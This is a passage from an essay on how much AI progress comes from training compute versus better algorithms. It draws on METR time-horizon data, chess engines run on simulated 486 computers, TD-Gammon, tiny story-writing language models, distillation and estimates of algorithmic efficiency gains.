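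GPT-4.5 had already disappointed OpenAI. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. This is compatible with tmychow's result, because a model can be as good as its compute predicts and still perform worse than a smaller one with better post-training.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the importance of training compute than it first appears. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A developer may also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and it is then unclear whether the large model's training compute should count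 toward the smaller model's. OpenAI also had reason to choose a smaller model, because testing new methods on one the size of GPT-4.5 would have taken too long.

Epoch AI expected the saving in compute to be temporary. Post-training had used little compute, so developers could increase it very quickly, but at that rate it would soon use as much as the rest of training. Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since credited GPT-6 Astra's abilities partly to large investments in both kinds of training, which fits the prediction, but it has not published the total compute used.

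### A speed-up without faster growth in compute

More recently, METR's staff examined unpublished data at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to researchers' use of AI in their own work, though they considered this number very uncertain.

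If they are right, better design search can double the rate of improvement while training compute grows no faster than before. But outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The plausible speed-up also ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at publicly released models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

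### Hillis and the early neural networks

Danny Hillis gives a historical reason to think that size matters more than new ideas. As a doctoral student under Minsky at MIT, he invented the Connection Machine, a computer with a very large number of simple processors working at once. He built it partly to run larger neural networks. In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, recorded in October 2016, he recalls that he increased the number of neurons by a factor of perhaps 10,000 but still needed a thousand to a million times more. He says that once other people had big enough machines and enough data, networks worked well with almost exactly the algorithms people had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s.

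This contradicts Minsky's view that knowledge and program design had held AI back. It also fits his admission that he had dropped large learning networks partly because he could not afford the neurons.

But Hillis understates how much the methods changed. Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit recogniser made far fewer mistakes once he added later ideas, without enlarging the network. Hillis was also talking about recognition, such as identifying a face from many weak clues, which he considered only one part of intelligence. He spoke before large language models existed, so he could not say whether the same explanation would cover reasoning or conversation.

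### Missing ideas

Yann LeCun, first author of the paper on the 1989 digit recogniser, thinks that no amount of training compute will turn language models into general AI. He argues that a general AI has to learn how the physical world behaves, largely by watching it, and plan by predicting the effects of its own actions, and that learning to predict text does not give it these abilities.

METR's results outside software offer some support. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models see poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

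However, METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields it studied. A field that is 100 times behind needs about 6.6 doublings to catch up, or just under four years at seven months per doubling. If that happens, either the ideas LeCun says are missing were unnecessary or developers found them along the way. Training models to reason was a new idea, although it uses the same kind of network that LeCun considers inadequate.

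### A shortage of data

A developer who follows the Chinchilla rule and increases compute fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. Starting from DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the developer would need more than 800 trillion after five years, and people do not write nearly fast enough to supply that much. Epoch AI lists the supply of good text and of practice problems for reinforcement learning among the possible limits on further growth.

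Under the re-estimated formula, extra parameters can make up for only part of this shortage of text. If text were the limit, learning would still be the barrier to general AI, but more computing power would do much less to remove it.

So far there is little sign of such a limit. During an investigation at Anthropic, METR's staff saw no major obstacle in data, computing power or algorithms that would stop progress over the following 12 months. They were not confident about this, because their understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

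### Reliability and judgement

In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy estimated that general AI was about a decade away, because models were not reliable enough and could not keep learning from experience as an employee does. After working on self-driving cars at Tesla, he expected that raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% would take about as much work as raising it from 90% to 99%.

The time horizons partly fit this concern. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold but the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. However, part of this gap may come from errors in the task lengths. METR (2026) thinks correcting these errors might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it is very unsure of both numbers. These corrections would reduce the ratio between Opus 4.6's two horizons from about ten to about six, the same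 as Opus 4.5's uncorrected ratio.

Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, which matters more for work that people cannot easily check. METR estimates that measuring it would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no marking errors.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that even the 80% horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, overstates what the models can do, because tests favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's data on its own staff's use of AI, in which this horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

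METR has started to test messier work as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to use on work like this because it needs scores that more computing power does not supply, and it is even harder to use when success takes months to judge, as with the choice of a research direction.

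## How far better algorithms reduce the machine needed

Minsky's remark implies that better algorithms can take the place of faster hardware. In chess, something close to this happened.

### Chess on a 486

hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated how well a modern chess program would play on old computers. A "hardware overhang" exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has written a good enough program for it. hippke used Stockfish 8, which searches through possible continuations and judges positions by rules that people wrote. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, Garry Kasparov had about 2,850 points when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997. hippke calculated that Stockfish would reach the same rating on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994.

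To simulate a 486 rather than use a real one, hippke limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine. He had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs, and measured how much its rating fell. He then used old speed tests to work out which computer could examine that many positions in tournament time. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, just under the 70 MIPS he estimated for a 100 MHz 486. A 66 MHz 486, at 54.5 MIPS, would play slightly worse. Moravec had estimated Deep Blue's speed at 3 million MIPS, so better programming made up for a roughly 44,000-fold difference in speed.

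Memory is a weak point in this estimate. hippke gave Stockfish 1 GB at every speed, 64 times the 16 MB of a well-equipped 486. He later wrote that memory usually changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but he gave no figure for 16 MB. His conversion probably underrates the 486, though, because old processors seem to examine about twice as many positions per MIPS as new ones.

The result supports McCarthy's complaint that Deep Blue used computation in place of understanding. It is also the closest thing to evidence for Yudkowsky's guess about a home computer from 1995, though only for one game. Even on a slow machine, Stockfish still examines thousands of positions a second, far more than McCarthy thought people do.

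### Hardware gains and software gains

In Christiano's comparison, modern software gave a fiftyfold saving at the 1995 championship, and modern hardware gave a saving of well over a thousandfold. He chose Stockfish 8 because versions from 12 onwards evaluate positions with a neural network, whose training takes computation before the program's first game. If a team in 1995 could not have run that training, part of the program's advantage would come from later computers rather than better ideas. He wanted to leave out opening books and endgame tables for the same reason when he proposed the experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*

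Stockfish 8 may still contain some results of this kind. Its developers test new versions against old ones, and a match between finished programs doesn't include the computation used in those test games. This testing is design search, and it would have been very slow on a 486.

Christiano also wanted to separate programs that are better on any machine from programs that are only better at using a fast one. He therefore proposed measuring both how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one on the old hardware, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one on new hardware.

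*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13. With equal thinking time on a modern processor, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. In a separate test, Rebel had to examine about 800 times as many positions per move as Stockfish to match it. Stockfish 13 has a trained network, so the 800 partly reflects training and is not directly comparable with Christiano's 50.

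Moving Rebel from a 90 MHz Pentium to a modern machine closed only 274 points, or 23%, of its 1,215-point gap with Stockfish 13 on a PC from 2020. hippke found that modern software had a smaller advantage on machines of the 386 era, the generation before the 486, because a very slow computer cannot do much with any algorithm. He guessed that even with future chess programs, the total saving in computing power on a 486 would stay below a thousandfold.

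Programs built around trained networks lose more strength on slow machines, but they can still play very well. By hippke's estimate, Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play as AlphaZero did, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, well above Kasparov's. Stockfish 8 needs about half as much computation to reach the same rating.

The board game Go provides a similar example. A reply to Christiano's question describes KataGo, a program with a network trained by self-play, as playing at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core while looking at only one continuation per move. Programs from before neural networks could not reach this level even on large clusters of computers. But the reply also calls training such a network on ordinary processors implausible, so a small machine can run a trained network that it probably could not have trained itself.

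### What a 486 could have learned by itself

In backgammon, a 486 could have done the learning as well. According to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself, at IBM in 1992. Its network estimated the chance of winning from each position. If it gave a position a 60% chance and the position after the next move a 70% chance, training adjusted the parameters to raise the first estimate. At the end of a game, the actual result replaced the later estimate. By 1993 the program had played 1.5 million games and was nearly as good as the best human players, who adopted some of its strategies.

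Epoch AI lists TD-Gammon's training compute as 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP. On a 486, this would take

1.8 × 10¹³ / 3 × 10⁶ = 6 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about ten weeks. Totals this old are rough. Epoch AI lists a zip-code network from 1989 at 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP, about eight times the count made earlier for Le Cun's digit recogniser. But even if the figure for TD-Gammon were several times too low, a patient owner could have trained it on a home computer within a year or so.

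Minsky's remark therefore holds for training a backgammon program as well as running one, and what people lacked was the method. But backgammon is unusually well suited to learning. The rules take little code, so the program can play as many practice games as it needs. The dice produce a wide variety of positions, and each game ends with a clear winner. A program that has to learn about law or medicine cannot produce its own experience this way.

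### Language models on DOS and Windows 98

Programmers have run small language models on 1990s computers. Most started from a short program by Karpathy, who also trained models with 260,000 to 110 million parameters to write children's stories. Yeo (2025) adapted the program to DOS and ran the 260,000-parameter model on a 66 MHz 486 with 32 MB of memory, at about two tokens a second. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* used a Pentium II. Another project, *vellm*, used an 83 MHz Pentium OverDrive, an upgrade chip for 486 computers, and stored each parameter in about one byte instead of four.

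| Machine | Parameters | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz, 32 MB | 260,000 | 2.08 |
| Pentium OverDrive, 83 MHz, 48 MB | 15 million | 0.27 |
| Pentium OverDrive, 83 MHz, 48 MB | 42 million | 0.11 |
| Pentium II, 128 MB | 260,000 | 39 |
| Pentium II, 128 MB | 15 million | 1.03 |
| Pentium II, 128 MB | 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimated) |

The billion-parameter model is Meta's Llama 3.2, the only one in the table that can do more than generate stories. It did not fit in memory, so EXO Labs timed a part that did and added the time needed to read from the disc, which gives an estimate of nearly two minutes per token.

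The first row provides a check on the speed assumed here for a 486. At two operations per parameter and 2.08 tokens a second, the 486 ran at about 1.1 million FLOP/s, roughly a third of the 3 million assumed. Yeo's version was a weekend project, and a more careful programmer might get closer to the chip's limit. This model uses only 512 different tokens, most of them shorter than a word, so a 486 running it writes more slowly than people speak.

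The smallest model writes mostly grammatical sentences, but its stories soon lose coherence. In one sample Karpathy published, a girl called Lily finds a ball too high to reach, apologises to herself for not knowing what to do, and then apologises to her mother.

*TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) examined how small a language model can be and still write coherent English. It used a collection of stories made for this purpose, containing only about 1,500 basic words, roughly the vocabulary of a child of three or four. Larger models do better. In one test, Lily likes cats and dogs, her mother refuses to let her have a dog, and the model has to write what she asks for instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters had her ask her mother for a dog again, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

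A model with 28 million parameters also continued a story about soup more sensibly than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters but was trained on a much wider range of text. At four bits per parameter, the smaller model would take up 14 MB and just fit on a 486, though the loss of precision might make its output too poor to use. It would take at least 19 seconds to produce each token.

A 486 could not have trained even the smallest of these models in a reasonable time. Karpathy's settings come to about 6.6 billion tokens of training, counting repeats, so the training compute is

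6 × 260,000 × 6.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP.

He recalled that this took about ten minutes on an A100, an AI chip from 2020. A 486 would need more than a hundred years.

### Learning from a larger model

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories that Eldan and Li used to train their small models. For each story, a program picked a noun, a verb and an adjective at random and asked the large model to use all three, which kept it from writing the same few stories repeatedly. The small models therefore learned from text that much larger models had already simplified.

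This is a form of distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. In another form, the small model learns from the large model's probabilities. If a sentence begins "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", ordinary text supplies one continuation, perhaps "a snack". A large model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the small model also learns that "food" and "something" would have been nearly as good, and that "Tuesday" would not. Each example contains more information, so the small model needs fewer of them.

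Distillation can make a small model seem to have needed much less computation than it did. Eldan and Li typically trained their models in less than a day on a single graphics processor. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a day is about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, more than two million times as much. Only part of that computation should count toward the stories, since GPT-4 has many other uses, but producing them would have been harder without a large model. Under the rule Christiano used for chess, the small model's skill would not count as a pure gain from better algorithms.

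The "densing law", proposed in 2024, is an attempt to measure the very rapid improvement in small models. It compares a model's "density" with that of a reference family. If a model with 1 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 3 billion, its density is 3. When the law was proposed, the highest density among openly available models had been doubling every three to four months.

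This trend is unlikely to last until a 486 could match DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, 74,000 times the half a million that a 486 could use at the speed of speech. A factor of 74,000 is about 16 doublings, so if the trend continued, a network of half a million parameters would match DeepSeek-V3 by about 2030. But half a million four-byte parameters take up only 2 MB, a two-hundredth of what a person learns in a century at Landauer's rate, and DeepSeek-V3 can answer questions on far more subjects than any one person.

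The trend must therefore break down somewhere between the models people have measured and a network small enough for a 486. Part of the trend also comes from distillation and from better training text, which larger models help to write and select. The trend measures how little is needed to run an ability that some model already has, and learning that ability may meanwhile have come to require more computation.

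### How fast training becomes cheaper

Algorithmic progress also reduces the computation needed for training, but estimates of its speed differ widely. Training DeepSeek-V3 on a 486 would take about 35 billion years. For several of these estimates, the table shows how long progress would have to continue at the same rate before a 486 could do the training in one year.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly improvement | Years until a 486 could do it |
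|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, from experiments on known innovations | 2.1-fold | 33 |
| Text prediction, from published models | 2.8-fold | 23 |
| Scores on a range of tests | about 6-fold | 14 |
| Later models catching up with the best scores | 16- to 60-fold | 9 to 6 |

The first two rates measure only how well a model predicts text for a given amount of training. Test scores also reflect improvements in post-training, such as teaching a model to reason, so they give a higher rate. The highest rate measures how quickly cheaper models reach a score that once required an expensive one. Developers who are catching up already know that the score is possible. They can also often train on the leader's output, so this rate probably includes a good deal of distillation.

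*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason not to apply any of these rates to a 486. Ho and colleagues, the source of the 2.8-fold rate, had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach's team removed or replaced innovations one at a time in a small modern model. Most of them improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but when the team tested the innovations together, the total was only 7.9, because some of them overlap.

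The small experiments did not test some changes, such as better text and mixtures of experts. Adding published estimates for these brought the total to about 76. The figure of 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

Most of the missing progress appears only in large training runs. Before 2017, language models commonly used the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, can use all the earlier tokens directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extending this trend, they estimated a 352-fold difference at the amount of computation used to train leading models in 2023.

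A small difference in how fast two designs improve is enough to produce this. Suppose the error that training can remove falls as C^−0.05 for an old design and as C^−0.06 for a new one, where C is the training compute. To match the new design, the old one needs C^1.2, which is C^0.2 times as much. Each time the new design gets a thousand times more computation, its advantage grows fourfold. (These exponents are only for illustration.)

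With all the changes they could account for, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute but only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Even that run would take a 486 a hundred years. So over a decade in which language models appeared to need thousands of times less compute to train, the gain on a 486 would have been 20-fold or less. This resembles hippke's finding that modern chess programs lose part of their advantage on very slow machines.

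The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, which may exaggerate the gap. These doubts matter less for the 486, because Gundlach and colleagues did train small models.

These results don't rule out an algorithm that is much better on small machines. Researchers have had little reason to look for one, since developers with large budgets want methods that work well at large scale. Christiano similarly argued that a fair test of a modern chess program on an old machine would need a team that had kept working on small computers.

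### What fits in 16 MB

A 486 also has too little memory for most language models, no matter how efficiently they are trained. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, its 16 MB holds about 32 million parameters. EXO Labs describes a more compact format, BitNet, in which every parameter is −1, 0 or 1 and takes about 1.58 bits.

The re-estimated Chinchilla formula gives the error that would remain with unlimited training text. The last column expresses this error as the probability the model would typically give to the correct next token.

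| Bits per parameter | Parameters in 16 MB | Remaining error | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 million | 4.25 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 16 million | 3.32 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 32 million | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 1.58 | 81 million | 2.67 | 6.9% |

Chinchilla reaches 13.9%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%. With four-bit parameters, a 486 would fall far short of a 2022 model even after an infinitely long training run. The real figures would probably be worse, because the formula assumes that coarser parameters are as good as precise ones. Three of the four sizes are also smaller than any model in the original study.

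BitNet would help with speed as well as memory. Its parameters are all −1, 0 or 1, so the 486 could add, subtract or skip each input instead of multiplying, using its much faster whole-number arithmetic. If unpacking and adding each parameter took three instructions, a 54.5-MIPS chip could process about 18 million parameters a second. At three tokens a second, it could run a network of 6 million parameters instead of half a million.

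With more memory, the machine could store a larger model, but it would run too slowly to be practical. The 4 GB that a 486 can address would hold about 8 billion four-bit parameters, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99, almost as low as Chinchilla's. But with ordinary arithmetic, each token would take about an hour and a half.

The formula applies only to transformers that learn from a broad sample of text and store all their knowledge in their parameters. A different kind of program might need much less memory. For example, a table of every product of two four-digit numbers has 81 million entries, while long multiplication takes a few lines of code. Stockfish similarly computes good moves during play instead of storing them.

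A program could also keep facts on a disc and look them up, as the 486 view assumes. Much of the error in the table probably comes from names, dates and other details that a small network has no room for but a program with a good index could look up. Eldan and Li suspected that small models usually write badly because they have to absorb so many facts along with the language, and their stories support this. But understanding a question well enough to look up the right facts also takes knowledge, and no one has yet measured how many parameters a general AI would need for that knowledge alone.
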